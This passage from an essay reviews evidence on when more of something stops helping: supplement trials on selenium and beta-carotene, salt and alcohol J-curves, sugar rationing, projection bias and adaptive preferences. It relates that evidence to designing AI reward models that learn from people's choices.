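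Rich and poor people may also use the scale differently. Layard and colleagues assume that these differences are unrelated to income. In support, they cite evidence that people's answers correlate with their friends' ratings of them and with measurements of brain activity. These correlations show that the answers carry information, but they could exist even if rich and poor people rated the same life a point apart. In some of the surveys, a point is as large as the effect of a tenfold rise in income. If the very poorest rate their lives a point too high because they compare themselves with equally poor neighbours, the surveys understate how much the first increases in income help them. The estimated η is then too low, and a model using it would overestimate the benefit of making rich people richer.

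## Nutrition studies of when more starts to harm

Trials of vitamins and minerals record cancers and deaths, so their results do not depend on how people use a rating scale. Researchers have also given similar supplements both to people who were short of a nutrient and to people who already had plenty, which directly tests whether a benefit found among deprived people extends to well-fed ones. The trials provide evidence about what is good for people, but not about what people choose or enjoy.

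People's choices can be a poor guide to when more of a nutrient starts to harm them. *Selenium and Prostate Cancer Prevention* (Nicastro and Dunn, 2013) reports that about 30 per cent of American men over 50 took a supplement containing selenium, a trace mineral. Men who took these supplements also got more selenium from their food than men who didn't. A reward model fitted to their purchases would assign value to additional selenium even for people who already get enough.

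A J-shaped curve plots risk against intake. Risk falls as intake rises from a low level, reaches a minimum, and then climbs. The minimum is the turning point, because benefit is greatest where risk is lowest. When the rise at low intakes is as steep as the rise at high ones, researchers tend to call the curve U-shaped.

Over a wide enough range of intake, the harm from any essential nutrient must fall and then rise, since people fall ill with none of it and can poison themselves with too much. It is harder to find the intake at which harm is lowest. For selenium, Nicastro and Dunn report symptoms of deficiency below 11 micrograms a day and symptoms of poisoning at 800. American adults get about 109 micrograms a day from food, and the extremes are not enough to tell whether another 200 would help or harm someone at that level.

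### Similar pills in China and Finland

People in Linxian, a Chinese county, had low intakes of several vitamins and minerals and one of the world's highest rates of cancer of the oesophagus and upper stomach. William Blot and colleagues report a trial there in *Nutrition intervention trials in Linxian, China* (1993). From 1986 to 1991, they followed 29,584 adults aged 40 to 69 and tested four combinations of nutrients, at one to two times the US recommended allowance. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups so that each combination went to half of the participants.

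One combination lowered the death rate by 9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 16 per cent), and deaths from stomach cancer were 21 per cent lower among people who took it. It contained 15 mg of beta-carotene (which the body converts to vitamin A), 30 mg of vitamin E and 50 micrograms of selenium.

The other three combinations had no significant effect on total mortality, although one included vitamin C. *On the effect of vitamin C intake on human health* reports that blood samples from 98 participants showed severe vitamin C deficiency before the trial. Correcting a shortage therefore doesn't always save lives, at least within five years. But vitamin C levels also rose in the placebo group, which weakened the test.

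In *Total and cancer mortality after supplementation with vitamins and minerals*, Qiao, Dawsey and colleagues followed the participants for another ten years after they stopped taking the pills. By then, 32.2 per cent of those who had taken the effective combination had died, compared with 33.6 per cent of the rest. Most of the benefit went to people under 55. Their deaths from oesophageal cancer were 17 per cent lower, but those among older people were 14 per cent higher. Even in a population short of nutrients, the supplement may have harmed some people although mortality was lower overall.

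Two large trials in better-fed populations found that supplements containing beta-carotene did harm. A developer who knew only the Linxian results might recommend beta-carotene to everyone. In Finland, researchers in the Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene (ATBC) trial gave 20 mg of beta-carotene a day to half of 29,133 male smokers for five to eight years. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports 18 per cent more lung cancer and 8 per cent more deaths among the men who took it. In the Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), people at high risk of lung cancer took both beta-carotene and vitamin A. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* (1996) reports that the organisers stopped the trial 21 months early.

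| Trial | Participants | Daily dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linxian | 29,584 adults with poor diets | 15 mg beta-carotene, 30 mg vitamin E, 50 µg selenium | 9% fewer deaths |
| ATBC | 29,133 Finnish male smokers | 20 mg beta-carotene | 18% more lung cancer, 8% more deaths |
| CARET | 18,314 people at high risk of lung cancer | 30 mg beta-carotene, 25,000 IU vitamin A | 28% more lung cancer, 17% more deaths |

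The trials differed in much more than nutrition, so their results don't establish that the Chinese participants were on the falling part of a J-shaped curve and the Western ones on the rising part. Every man in the Finnish trial smoked, while the Linxian trial recruited from the general population. The Chinese pill also contained vitamin E and selenium, so beta-carotene's share of the benefit is unknown. *Carotenoids and Markers of Oxidative Stress* notes that the supplements in ATBC and CARET were unusually easy to absorb and raised blood levels to about ten times what a normal diet produces.

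Smoking probably explains more of the harm than good nutrition does. In the Heart Protection Study, people took the same 20 mg a day for five years with no reported harm. American doctors in the Physicians' Health Study took 50 mg every other day for 13 years, also without harm. *Randomised β-carotene supplementation and incidence of cancer and cardiovascular disease in women* reports that the effect on lung cancer did not vary with starting beta-carotene level in either ATBC or CARET. If excess beta-carotene were the whole problem, the people who started with the most should have been harmed most. Starting level also made no difference in the Women's Health Study, where beta-carotene had no overall effect. The clearest hint that starting level matters came from the Physicians' Health Study, where the doctors with the lowest levels seemed to benefit most, but the trend was only marginally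 significant.

The Finnish result is still a failure of extrapolation. Researchers had observed that people with more beta-carotene in their blood got less lung cancer, then raised participants' blood levels far beyond the range they had observed. But the prediction failed at least partly because of the state of the participants' lungs, as well as the amount they took. The meal-planning example has the same distinction between an unfamiliar amount of meat and an unfamiliar kind of customer.

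### Selenium by starting level

The comparison is cleaner for selenium, because researchers gave the same 200 micrograms a day to people with different starting blood levels. In Qidong, a selenium-poor region of China, 226 carriers of hepatitis B took either that dose or a placebo for four years. Seven of the 113 people on placebo developed liver cancer, and none of those on selenium did. If selenium had no effect, all seven cases would fall in the placebo group in about one of every 140 such trials.

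The Nutritional Prevention of Cancer trial gave the same dose to 1,312 Americans with a history of skin cancer, living in areas where the soil has little selenium. Selenium did not prevent skin cancer, which the trial was designed to test. But Duffield-Lillico, Dalkin and colleagues (2003), in *Selenium supplementation, baseline plasma selenium status and incidence of prostate cancer*, found 49 per cent less prostate cancer among men taking selenium, with a significant benefit only for those whose plasma selenium started below 123 nanograms per millilitre. Stranges, Marshall and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Long-Term Selenium Supplementation on the Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes*, found 55 per cent more diabetes in the selenium group of the same trial.

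In the table, a ratio of 1 means selenium made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means twice the rate of disease. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Selenium level at the start | Prostate cancer | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.14 (0.02–0.59) | 1.13 (0.58–2.18) |
| Middle third | 0.39 (0.14–0.99) | 1.36 (0.60–3.09) |
| Highest third | 1.20 (0.50–2.97) | 2.70 (1.30–5.61) |

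The results in both columns get worse as the starting selenium level rises, but the limit seems to differ between the two diseases. Among people in the middle third of starting levels, selenium seemed to prevent prostate cancer but may already have been raising the risk of diabetes. The point at which more selenium stops being good for people can therefore depend on the disease, so setting a single limit requires deciding how to weigh one disease against the other.

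These figures come from few cases, however. The diabetes column is based on 97 people, and the researchers had not set out to study either disease. A much larger trial, the Selenium and Vitamin E Cancer Prevention Trial (SELECT), tested the prostate result by assigning 35,533 men in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico to selenium, vitamin E, both or neither. Their average starting selenium level was 135 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 114 in the earlier trial, and 78 per cent of them started above the range in which selenium had seemed to help.

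A developer who extrapolated the average benefit from the first trial would have predicted about half as much prostate cancer in the selenium group, while one who accounted for starting selenium levels would have predicted little or no benefit. The second prediction was right. In SELECT, men on selenium alone had 9 per cent more prostate cancer than men on placebo, but the difference was not significant. SELECT did not confirm the earlier trial's diabetes finding, however. In that trial, selenium had nearly tripled diabetes in the third of participants with the highest starting levels, and most men in SELECT had similar levels. Yet diabetes in SELECT was only 4 per cent more common with selenium alone than with placebo, with a 99 per cent confidence interval from 7 per cent lower to 17 per cent higher. The earlier increase was probably mostly due to chance.

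Kristal, Darke and colleagues (2014), in *Baseline Selenium Status and Effects of Selenium and Vitamin E Supplementation*, used toenail clippings to estimate the selenium levels of men in SELECT before the trial. Among the 40 per cent with the highest levels, selenium supplements raised the risk of high-grade prostate cancer, the more dangerous kind, by 91 per cent. They chose that cut-off after seeing the initial results, which makes the finding less reliable. They found no significant benefit among men with the lowest levels, even when they lowered the cut-offs to match the earlier trial more closely. Few men in SELECT were deficient in selenium, so the trial could not establish how supplements affect people who are.

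Defenders of selenium point out that the first trial used selenium-rich yeast, while SELECT used selenomethionine, the main selenium compound in that yeast. Nicastro and Dunn think this difference is unlikely to be a major reason for the result, because the two forms had similar effects on the prostates of dogs, but they want a comparison in humans.

In the SELECT trial, vitamin E raised the risk of prostate cancer by 17 per cent overall. Kristal and colleagues found a 63 per cent increase among men who were low in selenium and no effect among men with more. The dose at which one nutrient starts to harm may therefore depend on how much a person has of another, which a curve with a single input cannot represent.

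The starting level at which a supplement stops helping is lower than the level at which more starts to harm. Suppose risk rises equally fast on either side of the best level, and a pill raises everyone's level by d. The pill then helps only those who start more than d/2 below the best level, because everyone else ends up at least as far from it as they began. In the first selenium trial, the average level rose from 114 to 190, so d was 76. If the benefit ran out at a starting level of 123, the best level would be about 161. An average man in SELECT went from 135 to about 225, so on this curve he started 26 below the best level and finished 64 above it. A pill less than a third as strong would have helped him. The real curve is unlikely to be so regular, but the example shows how a trial of one large dose can find harm in people who would have gained from a small one.

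### Salt and the Kawasaki formula

Trials large enough to record thousands of deaths are expensive, so most evidence for J-shaped curves comes from studies that record what people already consume and track who falls ill. The best-known dispute about such a curve concerns sodium, the main component of salt that affects blood pressure. The Prospective Urban Rural Epidemiology study (PURE) estimated sodium intake for 101,945 people in 17 countries and followed them for an average of 3.7 years. *Sodium*, a review for the 2023 Nordic nutrition guidelines, reports that PURE found a higher risk of death or cardiovascular disease in people consuming 7 grams or more a day, and in those consuming less than 3 grams, than in people consuming 4 to 6 grams.

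Reverse causation, in which illness changes intake, could explain the excess risk at low intakes. Doctors tell patients with heart disease to cut down on salt. If the patients comply and then die of the disease, a low-salt diet will look dangerous. In PURE, the people with low estimated intakes were older than the comparison group, and more of them had cardiovascular disease or took medicine for it.

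Measurement error is another. The most reliable way to measure sodium intake is to collect all of a person's urine for 24 hours, on several occasions. PURE took one morning sample and applied the Kawasaki formula, which *The metabolic signature of salt intake* gives in full. It can be written as

$$\text{sodium (mg a day)} = 22.99 \times 16.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{Na}}{\text{Cr}} \times C}$$

Na is the concentration of sodium in the sample, and Cr is the concentration of creatinine, a waste product from muscle. C is the amount of creatinine the person is predicted to excrete in a day, based on sex, age, weight and height. For men, C falls by 12.63 mg with each year of age and rises by 15.12 mg with each kilogram of weight.

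The formula can give two men different estimates of sodium intake even if they have the same ratio of sodium to creatinine. At a ratio of 0.1 millimoles per milligram, a 50-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms and is 175 centimetres tall gets an estimate of 5.0 grams a day. A 75-year-old who weighs 60 kilograms and is 170 centimetres tall gets 4.0 grams. The formula adjusts for age and body size because older and smaller people excrete less creatinine. But age and weight also predict death for reasons unrelated to salt, and the adjustment makes them partly determine who counts as a low-salt eater.

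*No U‐turn on sodium reduction* adds that single urine samples overestimate salt intake in people who eat little and underestimate it in people who eat a lot. This compression alone cannot turn a rising line into a J-shaped curve, because it keeps everyone in the same order. A false J can appear only if the formula also ranks some people wrongly and those it wrongly places at the bottom are unusually likely to die.

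He, Campbell, Ma and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 2,974 people from the Trials of Hypertension Prevention, who had each provided several 24-hour urine collections. When intake was averaged over three to seven collections, mortality rose linearly with sodium. When the researchers applied the Kawasaki formula to the same people, the relationship became J-shaped. The formula also overestimated intake by an average of 1.3 grams a day. *Salt and cardiovascular disease in PURE* reports that using a single 24-hour collection per person also changed the shape of the relationship, because one day is a poor guide to a person's usual diet.

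This is strong evidence that the formula can create a J-shaped curve, because both analyses used the same people and the same deaths. It is weaker evidence that no true J exists, because a sample of 2,974 could easily miss a small rise in risk at the lowest intakes.

Researchers who use the Kawasaki formula have several replies. The first is from Graudal (2019), who argued in *Errors in application of the Kawasaki formula to estimate sodium intake* that He and colleagues had misapplied the formula by using concentrations from 24-hour collections, when it is meant for the second urine of the morning. *Spot Urine Formulas to Estimate 24-Hour Urinary Sodium Excretion* checked this objection with data from Bangladesh and found that both kinds of sample gave a similar relation between estimated sodium and blood pressure. That weakens the objection, although the check did not cover deaths.

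Another reply comes from *Sodium Intake and Incident Atrial Fibrillation in Individuals With Vascular Disease*, which used the formula in a study of 40 countries and argues that 24-hour collections are unfeasible on that scale and introduce their own bias. In one American survey, only about 75 per cent of people completed them, and those who did differed from the rest in age, weight and blood pressure. Defenders also cite a validation study in which the formula's estimates agreed fairly well with 24-hour measurements, with a coefficient of 0.71 out of a possible 1. That figure covers all participants together, so it doesn't rule out errors concentrated among sick or elderly people.

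*The relationship between dietary sodium intake and all-cause mortality*, a 2025 study of people with fatty liver disease, still argues for a U-shape, on the grounds that sodium is an essential nutrient and too little must be harmful. A 2026 review, *Pathophysiological Mechanisms and Clinical Controversies of Sodium-Induced Hypertension*, calls the question contentious but reports that studies with repeated 24-hour urine collections tend to find a roughly straight line.

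The argument from essential nutrients is correct, but it does not show that the minimum is 3 grams. Even if the bend in PURE's curve is real, its position depends on the formula used to estimate intake from urine. If the average overestimate of 1.3 grams applied there, an estimated intake of 3 grams would be a true intake of about 1.7. *High Dietary Sodium, Measured Using Spot Urine Samples* applied three standard formulas to the same population in Haiti and got average intakes of 5.0, 3.8 and 3.5 grams a day.

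### Alcohol and people who have stopped drinking

Many studies have found that light drinkers live longer than non-drinkers. This may be partly because researchers often counted former drinkers as non-drinkers, including some who had quit because they were ill.

In an invented example, 10 per cent of 1,000 lifelong abstainers die during a study, as do 10 per cent of light drinkers and 15 per cent of heavy drinkers, so light drinking makes no difference. If the study also counts 500 former drinkers as non-drinkers, and 25 per cent of them die, the non-drinking group has 225 deaths among 1,500 people, or 15 per cent. Light drinkers then appear to have a third less risk than non-drinkers, and the risk curve is U-shaped instead of flat at first and then rising.

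Kaye Fillmore and colleagues argued in 2006 that most published studies had wrongly counted former drinkers as abstainers, and that the few without this error showed no significant protective effect from light drinking. Removing former drinkers still leaves a biased comparison, because light drinkers in rich countries also tend to have more money and better health habits than lifelong abstainers.

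Researchers use genetic studies to try to avoid both problems. Some people in East Asia inherit variants that make alcohol unpleasant, so they drink less. Since people receive these variants at conception, later illness cannot cause them. Comparing carriers with non-carriers is called Mendelian randomisation, and it resembles a trial in which chance assigns people to drink more or less. In 2019, Iona Millwood and colleagues published such an analysis using data from a study of about half a million Chinese adults. Men who reported moderate drinking had fewer strokes than men who reported none, but when the researchers predicted drinking from genes, stroke risk rose steadily with predicted intake. Women drank little whichever variants they had, and their stroke risk showed no such pattern, so the variants are unlikely to affect stroke except through drinking. For heart attacks, the genetic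 analysis showed neither clear protection nor clear harm from alcohol.

The J-curve still has defenders. In December 2024, a committee of the US National Academies compared moderate drinkers with people who had never drunk, a group that excludes former drinkers, and concluded with moderate certainty that the moderate drinkers had lower mortality. A month later, a draft report for a federal body found that the risk of dying from alcohol begins at low levels of drinking. The National Academies' conclusion rests on observational studies, so differences in wealth and habits could still explain the lower mortality. The genetic studies mostly compare average levels of drinking, so they may be too coarse to detect a small benefit from very light drinking.

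### Vitamin D and a faulty genetic method

A second method can also be wrong, as a genetic analysis of vitamin D was. People with low vitamin D levels die younger, and mortality falls by smaller amounts as levels rise. The analysis, published in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* in October 2021, suggested that more vitamin D would save lives among people with low levels. This fit the pattern expected under scarcity, where only deprived people benefit from getting more.

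To find such a pattern, researchers must compare carriers and non-carriers separately at low, middle and high levels of vitamin D. They can't sort people by measured level, because the genes have already changed it. The 2021 paper instead subtracted the average genetic effect from each carrier's level and sorted people by the result. This works only if the genes raise everyone's vitamin D by the same amount, an assumption researchers call the constant genetic effect assumption.

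Suppose instead that the genes raise everyone's level by a tenth, and that the average level without them is 60 units. The average genetic effect is then 6 units, which the method subtracts from each carrier's level. A carrier who would have had 30 units without the genes has 33, so the method records 27 and compares that carrier with non-carriers whose natural level is 27. Throughout the lowest group, the non-carriers used for comparison naturally have less vitamin D, and may be frailer or spend less time outdoors. The carriers die less often because they were healthier to start with, but the analysis attributes the difference to the vitamin D from their genes. At high levels the error reverses. A carrier with a natural level of 90 has 99, which the method records as 93, so carriers there are less healthy than the non-carriers they are compared with. The method would therefore show a benefit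 at low levels and harm at high ones even if vitamin D had no effect.

Readers and the researchers themselves raised concerns with the journal in November 2022, according to its notice, *Retraction and republication* (2024). The journal later retracted the paper and published a corrected version, *Estimating dose-response relationships for vitamin D*, which sorted people by a different method that does not require a constant genetic effect. It found no genetic evidence that vitamin D lowers mortality, even among people with low levels. In *Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates*, one of the original researchers regrets that a main conclusion was probably misleading, but adds that the new analysis does not prove vitamin D has no effect.

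In *Non-linear Mendelian randomization*, Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both the original method and its replacement on negative controls, outcomes that the substance under study should not affect, and found bias in each. *Vitamin D and Cardiovascular Health*, a 2025 review, reports that analyses of this type had implied that higher LDL cholesterol protects against heart disease, although it is one of the best-established causes.

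The same review notes that another journal retracted a similar vitamin D paper in February 2025. The review still supports a role for vitamin D in preventing disease, and argues that researchers should weigh several kinds of evidence instead of relying on trials alone. Supporters can fairly object that most large trials recruited people who already had enough vitamin D, which the corrected paper acknowledges. By August 2026, *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion* had excluded the retracted analysis as evidence of any benefit to the heart. It is less certain whether vitamin D helps people who are severely deficient than whether it helps everyone else.

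### Bends that bad data hide

The same faults can hide a real turning point. Random errors in measuring intake mix people from either side of the minimum and flatten the curve. When intakes and errors are both normally distributed, the measured slope shrinks in proportion to the reliability of the measurement, and the curvature shrinks in proportion to the square of that reliability. Defenders of the Kawasaki formula cite a figure of 0.71. If that figure is treated as the formula's reliability, and its errors were purely random, a study using it would find 71 per cent of the true slope but only about half of the true curvature.

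Healthy habits can also hide the point where more starts to harm. The observational studies that led to the beta-carotene trials compared people who ate a lot of fruit and vegetables with people who ate little. *Applying Mendelian randomization to appraise causality in relationships between nutrition and cancer* suggests that similar differences may explain why selenium looked protective before SELECT. If people who take more of something are healthier for other reasons, their good health can cancel out the harm from excess, and more will always look better in the data.

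Formal tests for a U-shape can't distinguish a true bend from a false one of this kind, because the J in PURE's estimates is present in the data. Evidence with different weaknesses is more useful, such as a trial that reports results by starting level, better measurements of the same people, or an outside event like the end of sugar rationing. Sometimes the bend remains but is weaker. *Causal inference in health and disease* reports that the J-shaped relation between body mass index and mortality was flatter in genetic analyses than in observational ones, though the same family of methods failed for vitamin D.

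The selenium finding may never get a second test, because Kristal and colleagues think another large trial of high doses to prevent cancer is unlikely. They advise men over 55 not to exceed the recommended intake, based on a harm found in one part of one trial's sample.

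## People and animals moved from scarcity to plenty

Rich and poor people differ in more than wealth. Rich people may have grown up on different food or pay more attention to their health, and either could explain why they stop at a different amount of meat. Following the same people from scarcity to plenty rules out explanations based on traits that stay fixed. Researchers still have to allow for age, prices and anything else that changes meanwhile, so it helps to follow a second group that remains in scarcity.

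*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes a study in which people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without a new kidney. After a year, those who had received a kidney rated their quality of life lower than they had predicted, and those without one rated it higher. The patients were right that a kidney would help, but they overestimated how much.

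### Predicting fullness while hungry

Loewenstein and colleagues explain such errors by projection bias, in which people expect their tastes to change less than they will. Let u(c, s) be the value of consuming c in state s. A person who is now in state s′ predicts the value in a future state s as

$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s')$$

If α is 0, the prediction is correct, and if α is 1, the person expects no change in taste. Suppose a plate of food is worth 10 to a hungry person and 2 to the same person when full, and α is 0.5. While hungry, the person predicts that after a good meal the plate will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, three times its true value.

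The bias also moves the turning point. Suppose x portions are worth 10x − x² to a hungry person, which peaks at five portions, and 4x − x² to a full one, which peaks at two. With α at 0.5, a hungry person who tries to answer for a full one will use 7x − x², which peaks at 3.5. Showing the meal planner's hungry families larger menus would therefore reveal a turning point, but one that is too high for a full person. To a full person, 3.5 portions are worth only 1.75, while two are worth 4.

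The best-known test with food is in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998). They offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam, who each chose one to receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Half the employees chose just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Within each half, some were due to receive their snack just after lunch and the others late in the afternoon. When Read and van Leeuwen brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

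| State when planning | State when eating | Planned an unhealthy snack | Took one on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People allowed for how hungry they would be, but not enough. Among those who would be full when the snack came, 42 per cent of the hungry planners chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of the full ones. If we treat the shares as values, and take the plans of people whose state would not change as correct, hungry planners' choices were shifted 31 per cent of the way towards their present tastes (16 points out of 52) and full planners' choices 42 per cent. These figures are rough estimates of α. Each group had only 50 people, and time of day may have affected their choices other than through hunger.

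The last column casts doubt on Loewenstein and colleagues' suggestion that the plans of people whose state would not change can be read as their true preferences. Of the employees who were full both times, 26 per cent planned an unhealthy snack but 70 per cent took one. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the pull of immediate pleasure rather than to projection bias, because these people could predict their appetite from how they already felt. So even with perfect data on full people, a developer would have to decide whether to treat the plan or the choice on the day as the true preference. The plan was probably closer to what was good for the employees.

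Tiredness changes tastes much as fullness does. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) analyzes the consequences in theory, without an experiment. In its example, Anna is a student with a projection bias, α, of 0.5. Each hour of study is worth 3 to her, and the disutility of continuing after e hours is e, so the right amount is three hours. Before she starts, she feels fresh, underestimates how tired she will get, and plans six hours. After two hours she plans four in total, and after three she stops, which is the right amount.

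Anna's mistaken plans do no harm because she can revise them. Working e hours takes away e²/2 points in total, so three hours leave her with 9 − 4.5, or 4.5 points. If an assistant had held her to her first plan, she would have gained 18 points and lost 18, leaving her with nothing. This is a reason for the meal planner to serve small portions and offer more, rather than take a month's order from someone who is hungry. Deciding as one goes along doesn't always help, though. Kaufmann shows that when the reward comes only on completion, people like Anna start some tasks that are not worth finishing, and may give up after doing much of the work.

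### Rats that had never eaten the food when full

The Amsterdam employees predicted badly even though they had been hungry and full thousands of times. A family that has never had plenty of meat has no such experience, and experiments on rats by the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson suggest that this matters a lot.

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes Balleine's original experiment, in which he trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Half of the rats had already eaten the pellets on days when they were not hungry. After the last training session, he gave some rats from each half as much food as they wanted and kept the others hungry, then tested how often they pressed. The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not find out how much they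 now liked them by eating more.

The full rats that had eaten the pellets only when hungry pressed the lever as often as the hungry rats did. Only the full rats that had eaten the pellets in both states pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. An animal has to consume something in a given state to learn what it is worth in that state. Until a rat has eaten the pellets when full, it acts on the value it learned when hungry.

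Lopez and colleagues repeated the test with thirst, using 32 rats and a sweet or starchy drink. Rats that had tried the drink only when thirsty, and then had free access to water, pressed the lever at 107 per cent of their rate in the last training session. Those that had tried it when they had plenty of water pressed at 40 per cent. When the lever delivered the drink again, the two groups pressed at similar rates, 77 and 71 per cent. In a further experiment, rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Tasting one drink when not thirsty reduced only the action that earned it, so the experience hadn't simply made the rats less active.

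The error also occurs when animals move from plenty to scarcity. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reports that rats trained while full don't work harder for food once they are hungry until they have eaten that food while hungry. It reports similar results for warmth and sex. Habit also matters, since rats trained for longer while hungry needed more experience of the pellets while full before they pressed the lever less.

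*incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a finding that seems to contradict all this. Rats that lacked salt for the first time in their lives behaved as if they already knew that salt water would satisfy them. Burton and Balleine's distinction between two kinds of behaviour may reconcile the results. An animal's reactions to a signal for food or drink, such as approaching it, change as soon as its needs do, while deliberate work towards a goal changes only after the animal has tasted the result. If people are similar, a full person might lose interest in the smell of a roast at once but still buy the usual amount of meat.

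Rats are a limited guide to families, since people can read about rich diets, watch their neighbours and reason about being full. But the experiments raise the possibility that some choosers have no access to their future tastes. The formula for projection bias leaves this out, because it mixes a person's present tastes with their true future tastes and so assumes some access to both. A rat that has never eaten pellets when full appears to have access only to its present tastes, as if its α were 1. However well the developers designed their questions about plenty, they would learn only about scarcity from such a chooser, so they would have to provide plenty before asking.

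### Britain after sugar rationing

Britain's whole population gained freer access to sugar when rationing of it ended in 1953. *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Tadeja Gracner, Claire Boone and Paul Gertler that adults ate an average of 41 grams of sugar a day in early 1953 and around 80 by the third quarter of 1954. Their consumption of other foods changed little.

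Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Reply to Cirillo*, note that the government raised the weekly sugar ration from 10 ounces (40.5 grams a day) to 14 in April 1953 and to 16 (65 grams a day) in May, then abolished it in September. Cirillo (2026), in *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, puts household intake at about 63 grams a day that summer, just before abolition. Households were therefore eating almost exactly what the ration allowed, both before and after it went up, so records from either period would have shown only that people wanted at least that much. A model fitted to those records could have put the amount people wanted at 70 grams a day or at 200. Only the end of rationing showed that it was around 80 at shop prices, and people might have taken more if sugar had been free.

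Eighty grams of sugar was probably too much for the youngest. Gracner, Boone and Gertler compared people conceived shortly before sugar rationing ended with people conceived shortly after. Those who had spent their early life under rationing had about 35 per cent less risk of type 2 diabetes in adulthood and 20 per cent less risk of high blood pressure. Zheng and colleagues applied the same method to heart disease and strokes in 63,433 people. The rate was 20 per cent lower among those exposed to rationing in the womb and for one to two years after birth. The adults chose the sugar but their children suffered much of the harm, so even a perfect record of what the adults enjoyed would have missed it.

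Cirillo disputes how much of this is due to sugar. Much of the rise came before the September date that researchers use to separate the groups, people also ate more fat, and babies' rations did include sugar, although some of the studies had assumed that infants got almost none. Zhu and Zhang, whose study linked rationing to lower rates of cancer, replied that moving the date to March or June barely changes their results. They also showed that one of Cirillo's comparisons had confused grams with tens of grams, turning a 3 per cent fall in fruit and vegetables into an apparent 9 per cent rise. But they accept that their results measure the effect of growing up under rationing, not of a known dose of sugar. The evidence that early plenty did harm is fairly good, but it can't show at what dose of sugar the harm began.

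Early plenty may also have changed what people wanted later. In *The Sweet Life*, Gertler and Gracner (2022) link a sugar-rich infancy to poor health in old age and identify higher sugar consumption throughout life as a likely reason. If that is right, how much a person needs to feel satisfied depends partly on what they grew up with. A limit measured among adults raised on rations would then be too low for their children.

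### Sudden money

Winning a lottery suddenly gives people more money, much as the end of rationing gave them more sugar. Chance decides who wins, so the results can't be due to happier people earning more. In a study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Those who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Money thus seems to keep improving people's judgement of their lives more than it improves their mood, as the American surveys had suggested.

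An earlier study of Swedish lotteries by the same three economists and Matthew Notowidigdo found that winning reduced people's earnings only modestly. This is weak evidence that winners still wanted more money, since some may have kept their jobs because they enjoyed their colleagues' company or found the work interesting. Most of these players were also comfortable by world standards before they won, so they are a better guide to moving from enough to plenty than to leaving poverty.

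Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn covered a wider range in 2022. Two wealthy donors gave 10,000 dollars to each of 200 people in seven countries, and the researchers compared the recipients with people who got nothing. Happiness rose about three times as much in the poorer countries as in the richer ones, and the benefit was still detectable among people with household incomes of up to 123,000 dollars. This supports the view that an extra dollar does less for the rich, without relying on comparisons of how happy rich and poor people were to begin with. The study followed people only for months, so it doesn't show how long the gains last. Neither the gifts nor the lottery prizes revealed an amount beyond which money made people worse off.

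### When people have stopped asking

Projection bias makes hungry people ask for more than they will want once they are full. Long deprivation can have the opposite effect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences adaptive when people come to want less because they can get less, without choosing to change. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content and from learning by experience that one prefers something else.

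The economist Amartya Sen worried that people adapt to deprivation in ways that hide it. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so Sen doubted that they were healthier than the widowers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not thought to protest about this until they learned from a government programme what they were entitled to, and then they began to demand it.

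Both errors can occur in one household. A family may overstate how much meat it will want next month because it is hungry tonight, and never mention a school place for its daughter because no girl in the village has had one. No single correction to the scores would fix both errors, since the score for meat is too high and the score for schooling is too low.

Critics object that the theory is paternalistic because it lets outsiders decide that poor people's stated wishes are not really their own, and that it is seldom used to discount the wishes of the rich. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued in 2002 that women who accept restrictive customs such as veiling are often bargaining. They know what they give up by following the custom and what they would lose by defying it, and they choose the better of two poor options. On this view their preferences are sound, and an AI system that overrode their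 choice could leave them worse off.

The objection is stronger against overriding people than against offering them more. Nussbaum proposes that governments should secure certain opportunities for everyone and leave people free to decline them. Elster suggested a test that follows the same person over time. If someone's preference changes when an option appears and changes back when it disappears, the preference was probably adaptive, whereas a preference learned from experience should last. Both approaches still require outside judgement, because someone must decide which opportunities to offer.

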